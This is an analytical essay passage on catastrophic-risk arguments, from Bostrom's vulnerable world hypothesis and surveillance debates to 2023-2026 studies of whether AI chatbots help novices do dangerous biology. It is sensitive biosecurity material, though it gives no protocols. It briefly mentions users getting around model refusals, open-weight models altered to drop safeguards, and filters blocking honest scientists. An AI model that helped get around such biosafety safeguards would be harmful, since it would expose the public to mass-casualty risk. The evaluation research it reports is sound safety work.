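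If the virus did leak, Rees was right about the danger of an accident, but he still has no example of a deliberate attack. Neither he nor Pinker suggests that anyone released it on purpose.

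## Nick Bostrom's thought experiment of easy nuclear weapons

Rees and Pinker argued about how many people could cause a catastrophe and how many of those would want to. Two years after their bet, Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) built a general argument on the same two numbers. Bill Joy had already warned that new technologies would not require hard-to-get materials as the bomb does, and Bostrom asked what would have happened if the bomb had not required them either.

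Bostrom compares inventing things to pulling balls out of an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has pulled one out yet, which he attributes to luck rather than care. He adds that people can't put a ball back. MacKenzie and Spinardi's idea of uninventing nuclear weapons works only because the weapons are hard to make.

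In the thought experiment, Leo Szilard discovers in 1933 that he can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, which is impossible in reality. If he keeps quiet, other physicists will soon discover the same thing. If he explains to them why they should stop, he spreads the secret himself. If he persuades President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics, the government has to close university departments without saying why, and the dismissed physicists try to guess the reason. Some guess correctly, and scientists abroad make the discovery independently.

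The government could try confiscating glass and batteries instead, but plenty would remain in attics and rubbish heaps. Bostrom expects extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious to destroy many cities. In his optimistic version, the survivors live without electricity and under constant surveillance, and the authorities might execute people on the spot for owning banned materials. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

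A calculation by the physicist Michael Nielsen makes the story a little less fanciful. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) works out that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 if bought as electricity. Bombs are expensive because of the particular materials that physics requires rather than the energy. In 1933, nobody knew what those materials would be.

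### What the hypothesis claims

According to the hypothesis, if people keep developing new technology, they will eventually gain abilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". This is Bostrom's term for the world's current state, and he defines it by three features.

1. Governments have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They can't watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes the act.
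2. The world has a limited capacity for global governance, with no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
3. People's motives vary widely. Many people mostly pursue their own money, status and comfort, and a few, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization whatever it cost them.

By "devastation" Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for more than a decade. As a share of humanity, 15 percent is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza. He set the threshold below human extinction because he thought devastation on this scale would be bad enough to make people accept drastic countermeasures.

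Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He gives no probability or date. Even if there is a black ball, he thinks civilization might escape ruin by changing one of the three features in time.

Easy nuclear weapons are only one of Bostrom's four kinds of black ball. Two others work through ordinary incentives. One is a weapon that rewards whichever state strikes first, and the other is a convenience, like burning fuel, that does terrible damage when billions of people enjoy it. The fourth is an accident, such as one caused by a careless experimenter. Bostrom points out that physicists correctly ruled out igniting the atmosphere, but their successors badly underestimated an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, which they expected to yield 6 megatons and which yielded 15.

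The danger from a lone actor depends on both how easy a weapon is to make and how much it can destroy. If five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to make one small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. But if the same five could release a disease that killed billions, he expects civilization would last only a few years.

### The arithmetic of rare people

Bostrom's article doesn't give a formula for the chance that someone attempts an attack, but a simple one can be derived. Suppose N people could attempt an attack, and each independently does so in a given year with probability p. The chance that a particular person doesn't try is 1 − p. The chance that nobody tries is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

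Let p be one in a million. The chance of at least one attempt in any year is then about 0.1 percent with 1,000 capable people and about 63 percent with a million. Most attempts would presumably fail, as all of Aum Shinrikyo's germ attacks did, so suppose only one in a hundred succeeds. The table also has a row for a technology that everyone on Earth could use, as in Bostrom's story.

| People with access | Chance of an attempt each year | Chance of a success each year | Even odds of a success within |
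|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% | about 69,000 years |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% | about 69 years |
| 8 billion | practically 100% | practically 100% | about 3 days |

A yearly chance of 1 percent comes to about 39 percent over 50 years. The people in the three rows are equally murderous and equally incompetent, and only the number with access differs. This comparison is the best argument for worrying about technologies that spread.

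When the risk is small, the three inputs multiply, so overestimating any of them tenfold overestimates the risk tenfold. Nobody knows p to anywhere near a factor of ten. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, but that is a share of people, not a yearly rate. If each such person makes one attempt in 50 years of adult life, a share of one in a million gives a p of one in 50 million, and the 1 percent in the middle row falls to 0.02 percent.

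The formula also treats access and motive as unrelated. Years of study may deter most people who want to kill strangers, which would make p lower among biologists than among the public, but a determined group can recruit biologists. Attackers are also not independent of one another. Bostrom expects the first attack to give others the idea, while governments would presumably clamp down after it.

People who study the subject disagree about even the rough size of p. Pinker thinks it is tiny, but *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that many people would be motivated if they had the means.

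### Two published models

Sotos (2017), a physician, used the same formula in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* to estimate how long civilizations last, hoping to explain why astronomers have found no sign of civilizations elsewhere. He multiplied the number of people or governments who control a means of ending civilization by the yearly probability that each one uses it, on purpose or by accident. The median survival time in years is about 0.7 divided by that product.

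To estimate how many people biotechnology might empower, Sotos searched a database of biomedical papers for work on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. He found more than 1.5 million authors, about 180,000 of them with five or more papers. He suggests that some future discovery might give these people the means to end civilization, not that they have it now. If 10,000 people had the means, and each had a one in 10 million chance of using it in any given year, civilization's median survival time would be about 700 years. But the risk would reach 1 percent after ten years. Sotos thinks this is the better figure for planning because defences take so long to develop.

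Sotos assumes that the weapon never fails and that defences never permanently catch up. He also has no measurement of the probability. The anthrax letters allow a crude estimate. If the FBI is right about who sent them, a pool of roughly 180,000 experienced scientists has produced one known attacker in 25 years, or one for every 4.5 million person-years. That is about a fifth of the one-in-a-million rate in the table. But a single case can't establish a rate, and the sender may not have wanted to kill many people, let alone everybody.

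In an earlier model by Cooper, which Sotos describes, humanity survives an average of 8,000 years. Each of 10 billion people has a one in 10 million chance per year of releasing a germ that kills about half the population. That works out to a thousand releases in the first year, so for most of the 8,000 years humanity must be a small remnant with too few people to produce an attacker very often.

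The least realistic feature of both models is that everybody has the same ability. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, asked whether the many people with few resources are more dangerous than the small number with many resources. In their model, an attacker has to complete a series of separate steps, and more powerful actors are more likely to complete each one.

A made-up example shows why the number of steps matters. Suppose a weak actor has a 10 percent chance of succeeding at each step, a strong actor has a 90 percent chance, and there are a thousand weak actors for each strong one. If an attack takes ten steps, the strong actor succeeds about a third of the time, while each weak actor has one chance in 10 billion, so the thousand weak actors together add almost nothing to the risk. If it takes four steps, a successful attack is still more likely to come from the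 strong actor, but if it takes three, it is more likely to come from one of the weak ones.

The full model in *Who Should We Fear More* behaves the same way. A powerful actor would be the most likely culprit in a biological attack, but the danger can shift quickly to weaker actors as an attack requires fewer steps. This is a more useful warning than a count of people with access because it draws attention to inventions that remove a step. However, it is based on assumed curves rather than data on attackers.

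Michael Montague (2023) of Johns Hopkins University argues in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* that one of the steps is so much harder than the others that no poorly funded attacker could get past it and cause a global catastrophe. He thinks governments should look for the large programmes that could, and worry less about restricting everyone else. If he is right, the millions in the table are mostly irrelevant. He acknowledges that he too is reasoning without much data.

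Nelson herself has since complained in an article that the field's preoccupation with the "lone wolf virus terrorist" leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes the article, which she wrote with Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

### Policing everyone

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. He dismisses a complete halt to technological development as unrealistic and ruinous, though he would slow the most dangerous research and speed up protective inventions. He also sees little hope in changing people's motives, because the few who still wanted to cause mass destruction might be enough to bring it about. That leaves preventive policing and global governance.

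Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive policing would involve. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that upload continuously. Software flags suspicious activity to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer through the tag or send a drone or the police. The system blurs intimate body parts and hides names and faces unless an investigator needs them. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately. He estimates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 percent of its economic output if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year.

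The number of people with access explains why Bostrom asks for so much surveillance. If a million people have access, a system that stops 99 percent of attempts cuts the yearly chance of a success from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, and the police need to watch only those million. If all 8 billion people have access, the same system still lets through enough attempts to make a success more likely than not in any given year. It would have to stop more than 99.98 percent of attempts to bring the risk down to 1 percent. The panopticon is therefore a remedy for technology that everyone can use, the case in the bottom row of the table. For a technology that only specialists can use, Bostrom says that screening laboratory staff could make a real difference, at least for a few years.

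Global governance would be needed because one state that refused to monitor its citizens could put all the others at risk. Bostrom compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates, even if its refusal came from respect for privacy. A world government could force it to comply, but so could a sufficiently dominant superpower, and that would be enough to satisfy the hypothesis.

Bostrom admits that stronger surveillance and global governance could protect despots and crush dissent, and that a world government in the wrong hands might be impossible to remove. He says almost nothing more about these dangers because he considers them well known. He claims only to have found one additional reason for such measures, and leaves it to others to weigh that reason against the other considerations.

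### Hanson on the trend and the cost of strong government

The economist Robin Hanson replied to a draft of Bostrom's paper in 2018 with a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He wrote that people in the technology world were saying small groups could do more and more damage with guns, germs, computers and so on, but that he had yet to see a data series that showed this for any of them. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Sandberg, who had looked at the lethality of weapons through history and found no strong trend in the damage small actors do.

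Individuals have not become much deadlier over a long period, which is a good reply to anyone who says the world is visibly moving towards easy mass destruction. It is a weaker objection to Bostrom's argument, because his black ball could arrive all at once. Nobody could have predicted Hiroshima from a chart of the largest explosions up to 1944. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy, insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Still, the lack of a trend should make people somewhat less worried, and defenders of Bostrom's hypothesis can't count every alarming invention as evidence for it while ignoring that record.

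Hanson also objected that Bostrom had looked for unfamiliar benefits of strong government but not for unfamiliar harms. He feared that extreme scenarios would make bad policy, just as lawyers say that extreme cases make bad law, because for every unlikely disaster that would justify more government, someone can imagine another that would justify less.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a global surveillance state could itself cause a worldwide disaster, with nobody outside to stop it. States caused the events that came closest to Bostrom's threshold. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 percent of humanity, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20 percent of their own population. The essay instead favors faster progress, so that vaccines and other antidotes arrive in time.

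Bostrom answers that his argument supports only the power to stop things that nearly everybody opposes. He thinks that using a surveillance system could require approval from several independent bodies, and that a careful project begun in calm times might head off a worse one built in a panic. These hopes are reasonable, but a government that can stop any act can also choose which acts to stop. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, an online discussion of the draft, one reader predicted that majorities would immediately use the system to enforce whatever norms they liked.

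The proposal to rely on antidotes works only if every danger has one and people find it soon enough. That is plausible for many diseases but not for nuclear explosions.

### Ćirković on shrinking the residual

The astronomer Milan Ćirković accepts much of the hypothesis but thinks Bostrom gave up too early on reducing the number of people who would cause a catastrophe. He argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that the apocalyptic residual isn't a fixed group, and that totalitarianism helps to create its members. The effect is named after a young astrophysicist in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Red Guards beat her father to death, and she later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If Ćirković is right, a surveillance state could create more of the people it was meant to catch.

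Bostrom had partly answered this in advance. He estimated that halving the residual would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows whether a black ball would need one attacker, a thousand, or a million. Halving the residual helps only if the number needed falls between the group's old and new sizes, which is a small part of that range.

But this estimate concerns whether devastation ever happens, and Ćirković is also interested in when. In the middle row of the table, halving the number of willing attackers halves the yearly risk, so the chance of devastation reaches 50% after about 139 years instead of about 69. Seventy more years to work on vaccines and detection would be worth having, and Bostrom himself favours buying time.

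Ćirković's choice of cause is the weaker part of his case. His main example is a fictional character, and the real people mentioned most often in this debate don't fit that cause well. Kaczynski and Ivins were Americans, and Asahara built his sect in democratic Japan.

Ćirković also wants researchers to map possible technologies in advance, so that people can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He points out that a good mechanic can find the part of a car that is about to fail without replacing every part. Bostrom also favours more risk assessment, but he notes that it can create dangerous information. A map that identified dangerous technologies for governments would also identify them for everyone else.

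### Nielsen on friendly worlds

Nielsen's notes are more sympathetic to the hypothesis than the other replies are. He contrasts it with a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which is the idea that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if governments stay as they are. He believed this for most of his life without examining it, and he suspects that most people who work in advanced technology still do.

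He concedes that nobody can test the vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual way. It concerns all possible future technologies, and the one decisive experiment would be to invent a black ball. He thinks people can still judge it more or less plausible from the surprises of the past. To show how well a danger could hide, he imagines a planet covered in magnesium dust under an atmosphere of carbon dioxide. Its inhabitants might never have seen a fire, and they would have no reason to suspect that one spark, with a little oxygen, could burn the whole surface. (He hasn't checked the chemistry in detail.)

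The imagined planet shows that a vulnerable world is conceivable, which few critics deny, but it provides no evidence that Earth is one. People can imagine safe planets just as easily, so the dispute comes down to intuition. Nielsen largely accepts this and observes that people's intuitions depend heavily on whether they trained as physicists, economists or security experts.

He calls Bostrom's remedy, the panopticon, extreme and suspects that there are other ways out. He also asks whether anyone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would protect people's liberties as well as their lives. He is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google and the American intelligence agencies seem to have done with far more information than the East German secret police ever had. Part of the reason may be that they operate in countries with courts, elections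 and competitors. A single global system would lack at least the competitors.

### Surveillance for a technology nobody has

The most natural objection is that a merely possible invention should not justify watching people. Governments could wait to build the surveillance system until somebody finds a black ball.

Bostrom replies that there might not be time to build a worldwide monitoring system after a dangerous discovery. A laboratory could publish a result one week, and a blogger could explain the next week how anyone might use it to cause mass destruction. The system would take many years to build, and international agreements often take decades. The superpowers lived in fear of nuclear war throughout the Cold War and still kept most of their weapons. He therefore raises the possibility of building the system early and leaving it mostly switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism"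 and admits that it would be risky even if the system were never fully switched on.

The point about timing is sound, but it shows only that waiting has a downside. To weigh that against the downsides of the system, one would need some idea of how likely a black ball is. Bostrom says his reason for surveillance is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable, but he gives no probability. Judge Warren gave none for his "disparity of risk" either. Without probabilities, the same argument also supports the opposite conclusion, since the danger of a permanent tyranny would justify refusing to build the system.

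In *How vulnerable is the world?*, a popular version from 2021, Bostrom and van der Merwe again decline to judge the balance. Yet they end by telling readers with influence over policing or global governance that fundamental changes in those areas might be the only way to stabilise civilization, which helps explain why many people read the argument as a recommendation. Their suggestions for the near future are much milder. They would give the Biological Weapons Convention more money and the power to verify compliance, make it easier for whistleblowers to report abuse, and have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that customers don't need their own synthesis machines.

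## Artificial intelligence as a teacher of dangerous biology, 2023 to 2026

Bostrom's argument depends on an invention that nobody has made. From 2023 on, some people who build AI systems said that their own products might come to resemble that invention, because anyone could use them to learn dangerous biology. These products were large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. They learn from enormous amounts of text, including a great deal of virology, and answer questions in ordinary language.

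### Amodei on ability and motive

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, made the case at length in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. The section on misuse takes its title from Bill Joy's phrase about a "surprising and terrible empowerment" of extreme individuals.

Killing on a large scale takes both motive and ability, and Amodei thinks few people have had both. Someone able to release a plague today is probably a molecular biologist with a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the discipline to acquire the skills. Amodei cites Kaczynski, Ivins and Aum Shinrikyo as exceptions, but notes that none of them used a contagious germ and believes they weren't capable of it.

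A capable AI system could give the loner a virologist's skill but not a virologist's reasons to use it responsibly. Amodei imagines a person of average ability who consults one for weeks or months, reporting each failure and getting advice on what to try next, much as people use a computer help line. This guidance concerns him more than facts a model might recite. In the simple formula for rare attackers, it would raise both the number of people with access and their average likelihood of attacking, since the newcomers would be likelier to attack than the biologists who had access before.

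In 2023 sceptics said that everything a model could tell an attacker was already on Google. Amodei replies that Google never supplied the practical know-how, and that by the end of that year models were adding something at certain steps. Sceptics then said that models helped only with theory. In response, he cites Anthropic's own measurements from mid-2025, which suggested that models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

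Amodei has more respect for an objection he says he has rarely heard, that the people who could use such help may not want it. Disturbed people are unpredictable and often impatient. A germ may infect the attacker, can't easily be aimed at chosen victims and doesn't fit the military fantasies of many violent people. Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection", because motives change and one attack would be enough. He thinks an attack is unlikely to come as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk that, among millions of people over a few years, someone will carry out one that kills millions.

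The point about ability and motive fits the record of the past few decades well. But the argument also needs a model to be able to supply the ability, including the tacit part, and that is a factual question which an essay can't settle. Amodei's position is a further reason to look for other evidence, since his company sells these systems and a warning about their power is also a kind of advertisement. (His company also pays for the worry, since he says that the filters it runs against biological misuse make up close to 5 percent of the cost of running some of its models.)

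### Safeguards before proof

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their safeguards in 2025. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, they did so because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons. This standard requires much less evidence than showing that the models do help. Based on the measurements that Amodei cites, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter precautions, which it calls AI Safety Level 3.

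Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. Anthropic therefore added a classifier, a separate program that checks what the model produces and blocks output that would help with a biological weapon. Amodei says the classifier has held up well against determined attempts to defeat it. He also says that some competitors have no such classifier, and that a company that has one could quietly drop it to save money because nothing obliges it to keep it. Neither safeguard stops a person who downloads an open-weight model and alters it.

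Luca Righetti, a senior author of the largest laboratory trial so far, defends acting before there is proof of danger. In an article for METR, a research group that tests AI systems, he points out that the recent filters probably took teams of engineers months to build. A good trial takes many weeks, but companies have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. A company that waited for a trial to show danger would have to build its defences in a hurry, with the model already on sale.

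The filters sometimes block questions from honest scientists. Righetti accepts this but thinks that using them early gives developers time to reduce mistaken refusals. His argument is persuasive for precautions that a company can later loosen, but it would be weaker for permanent restrictions, which ought to depend on what the trials find.

### Examinations

Much of the alarm in 2025 came from test scores. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic threats, wrote 322 difficult questions about what to do when a virology experiment goes wrong. About three dozen leading experts each answered some of the questions, averaging 22 percent. OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 percent of virologists on questions from their own specialties. By the spring of 2026, the latest models scored between 55 and 61 percent.

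A model's score doesn't measure uplift, since a person has to get the answers out of the model and use them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested this step with 57 novices and eight sets of problems, all on a computer. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy, and answered questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 had a technical background and could program. Most did one long task each, either with or without AI. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

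With AI, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. Accuracy itself rose a little more than threefold. On SecureBio's virology questions, the novices scored 28 percent with AI and 5 percent without.

Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The comparison was uneven, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI, while the novices had ample time. AI gave no advantage on one long virology task, for which the organisers had provided every participant with the key scientific paper. This suggests that much of AI's help on other tasks came from finding and digesting the literature.

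Almost 90 percent of the participants with AI showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards hardly hinder misuse. They may be right about the models of early 2025. But some of the questions were ordinary biology that a sensible filter should let through, and nobody in the study was trying to make anything.

### Ten employees at Los Alamos

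Los Alamos National Laboratory ran one of the first public trials in which novices had to do the laboratory work themselves (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*). The researchers asked ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory to make common laboratory bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet.

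On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes. The paper reports three for the other group, although the successes it describes add up to two. With groups this small, one person's result changes a group's success rate by 20 percentage points, and experts stepped in whenever somebody got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues say the study was a pilot to find out whether such an effect can be measured.

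In another test, a version of ChatGPT that could watch and talk repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none.

### The Active Site trial

The largest test took place in the summer of 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site, a non-profit that studies what AI can do in biology, recruited 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 77 of them, chosen at random, had the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The organisers used models without the usual safety filters, so the trial measured what the models could do rather than what the public could get from them.

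The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours each. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to work out a method and pick the right supplies from a list that included useless ones. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The three core tasks represented the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a virus that can't reproduce by itself instead of a dangerous one.

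This came much closer to a fair test than the Nth Country Experiment did, because the participants had to make things, not just design them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small amounts of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
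| Joining pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extra) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Hong and colleagues had promised in advance to judge the trial by the result in the last row. It amounts to four people with AI and five without, a difference chance easily explains. The other rows slightly favour the AI group, which also got further at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the organisers tracked and finished growing cells about six days sooner.

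The trial was too small to settle whether AI gave modest help. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish, but so few people did that the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less trust than the main result. The pooled estimate makes a very large benefit from the models of mid-2025 unlikely, but it is consistent with a moderate benefit or none.

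The conditions were easier than a lone actor's in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied the building, equipment and materials, and it split the work into separate tasks, so nobody had to set up a laboratory or carry one project through from start to finish. But the participants could not post questions online, ask a friend or study at home, and they had to stop after eight weeks. They were also paid to take part, and lacked the kind of obsession that kept Kaczynski at work for 17 years.

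### What the forecasters expected

The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. During the trial, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people what would happen. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was 12 percent success with the internet alone and 27 percent with AI.

The 17 virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30 and 40 percent. The 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, came closest, with 8 and 16 percent. The groups were small, so the ranking may not hold in larger ones. But the virologists may have forgotten what beginners find hard, as Theodore Taylor had.

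Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how likely people were to cause a major outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent before they saw the trial's results and 0.2 percent after. They said they would put the chance at 0.7 percent if a repeat of the trial found 25 percent success with AI and 5 percent without. In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert expected the yearly risk to rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent if models reached certain capabilities.

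The forecasters predicted that if the study were repeated, only 7 percent of the AI group would finish in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. They had just learned that their first guesses were too high, and may have overcorrected. On written tests, models have improved faster than most forecasters expected.

### Why good scores did not become finished experiments

The expert who writes an examination question uses the correct terms and includes the facts that matter. Without that help, a beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, guess which details are relevant, describe them, and then decide whether the answer makes sense. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the historian of weapons programmes who doubts that new tools remove the need for skill, told Hindustan Times that people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad.

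Zhang and colleagues found signs of the same difficulty in tests that involved no laboratory work. On most of the tests, models alone did better than novices did with the models' help. On one set of molecular biology questions, the models scored 49 percent, while novices who could consult them scored 25 percent. The novices must often have asked poor questions or rejected good answers.

A lack of tacit knowledge explains only some of the failures at the bench. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because videos show how a skilled person carries out a technique. But growing cells, the task that specialists had expected to depend heavily on such skill, was the easiest of the three core tasks, and more than half of the participants without AI completed it.

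In November 2026 SecureBio and RAND published a better explanation, based on the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that the models often gave wrong advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. Hong and colleagues had already seen this in the DNA task, where the models often recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for supplies sooner than the others, but those requests were correct no more often.

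A better chatbot would change little if the novices' only problem had been clumsiness, but if bad advice was a large part of the problem, the next model might remove that part without the novices becoming any more skilful.

How the participants used the models seems to matter less. Forty percent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, but those who sent more pictures, or used the models more in general, were not clearly more successful at growing cells.

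Producing a virus also requires every stage of the laboratory work to succeed, whereas an examination gives marks for each answer. In each group, 5 to 7 percent of people succeeded at both joining DNA and producing the virus. Judging by the rates in the table, only 2 or 3 percent would have done so if success at the two tasks had been unrelated, so the same able people tended to succeed at both. The average novice may therefore be a poor guide to what the most capable novices can do, and the capable ones are the main concern.

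### Old models and new ones

The trial ended on 22 August 2025, and Active Site published it six months later. By then, according to Hindustan Times, four new leading models with better biological abilities had appeared. Joe Torres, another senior author, said the newer models seemed less likely to produce plausible but wrong answers than the ones his team had tested. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that the advice became more accurate from mid-2025 to 2026, and that a 2026 model recommended the right materials where the older one recommended the wrong ones.

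So at least one of the reasons the novices failed has become weaker. The 5.2 percent and the upper limit of about 2.6 on how much the models helped are therefore out of date as descriptions of current systems. We still can't tell how many novices would succeed with a model from late 2026, because they would have to recognise good advice and carry it out.

The internet group's results should stay useful longer. Before the trial, specialists disagreed widely about how far a beginner could get alone, and the trial gives a measured baseline for comparing later groups. Righetti thinks this baseline is one of the trial's main uses. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the cost of one of the best-known written biology tests, and he would like such trials to run twice a year. Active Site planned a second one for 2026.

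Some newer tests resemble laboratory work more closely, though they don't take place in a laboratory. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which a model must interpret the kind of raw data that working scientists handle, including failed experiments and unclear images. OpenAI reports improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, along with areas where models still fall short. The tasks test a skill that the Active Site novices badly needed, but a model that interprets the data correctly still can't do the physical work.

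AI could also reduce the expertise a person needs to use specialised biology software, such as programs that predict how a protein will fold or design a new one. Amateurs find these programs confusing. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents, which are models that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions, and found that they could take the first steps in using such programs. Hong and colleagues' trial did not test this use of AI, because its participants worked from known genetic sequences.

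Researchers have to use harmless stand-ins to test whether a novice could make a biological weapon, because making the parts of a real one would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention. No trial will therefore answer the question directly, and researchers argue about how well the stand-ins compare with a real weapon.

### Novices, experts and states

People who regard novices as the main danger, including Amodei, start from the number of novices. If one person in a million would commit mass murder given the means, the United States has more than 300 such people, while a group of 200,000 trained biologists would probably include none, or perhaps one. In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) went further than Amodei and concluded that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons.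 The Active Site trial is evidence against that claim for beginners, but not for users who already have some training.

Others think experts matter more. Cassidy Nelson, who had criticised the field's focus on lone attackers, told Hindustan Times that people with an advanced degree in biology may be more likely to get real help from AI. They know what to ask and can spot a bad answer. They would also benefit from a better model sooner than novices, so a government that watched only novices might notice the danger late. The people who tried biological attacks in Aum Shinrikyo and, if the FBI is right, in the anthrax case had scientific training.

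Anthropic's tests partly support this view. Biologists with doctorates worked much faster and wrote better plans for complicated virology experiments with the company's models than with the internet alone, but every plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. The models also tended to encourage unworkable ideas. When Anthropic asked specialists to plan a catastrophic biological agent with its Mythos model, one evaluator noted that some of the model's suggestions "would actually guarantee failure".

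Amodei's point about motive weakens the case for focusing on experts, since very few of them want to kill anyone. Between the novice and the virologist, though, are many people who have a biology degree but lack one or two skills. A model that filled those gaps could matter more than one that tried to teach a beginner everything, and neither of the public laboratory trials included such people. Righetti wants trials with experts but warns that they will be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define.

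States have run by far the largest biological weapons programmes, but the Washington think tank CNAS (2024) judged them unlikely to attack on a large scale in the near term, because such weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. It found that lone actors, terrorists and apocalyptic groups had tried more often but achieved little, because the work is so complex. If that is right, AI would make more difference to small groups than to states, because the difficulty of the work is what holds small groups back.

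Righetti and Torres take the middle position that the present risk is modest but rising. Torres thinks the trial should calm fears about people with no scientific background. Righetti adds that a few novices did complete the core tasks, and that nobody should dismiss this. The laboratory evidence points to the same middle position, although "modest" describes the risk in the summer of 2025 better than the risk at the end of 2026.

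All three positions depend heavily on what happens in the laboratory, which is only part of an attack. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that researchers understand the operational side of a biological attack less well. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* tries to cover more than the laboratory work. It divides an attack into stages, estimates each one from past cases, forecasts and interviews, and examines how the risk would change if a future system could also coach an attacker in planning. The method is sensible, but so few attacks are on record that many of the inputs are still informed guesses.

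### A survey of 272 experts

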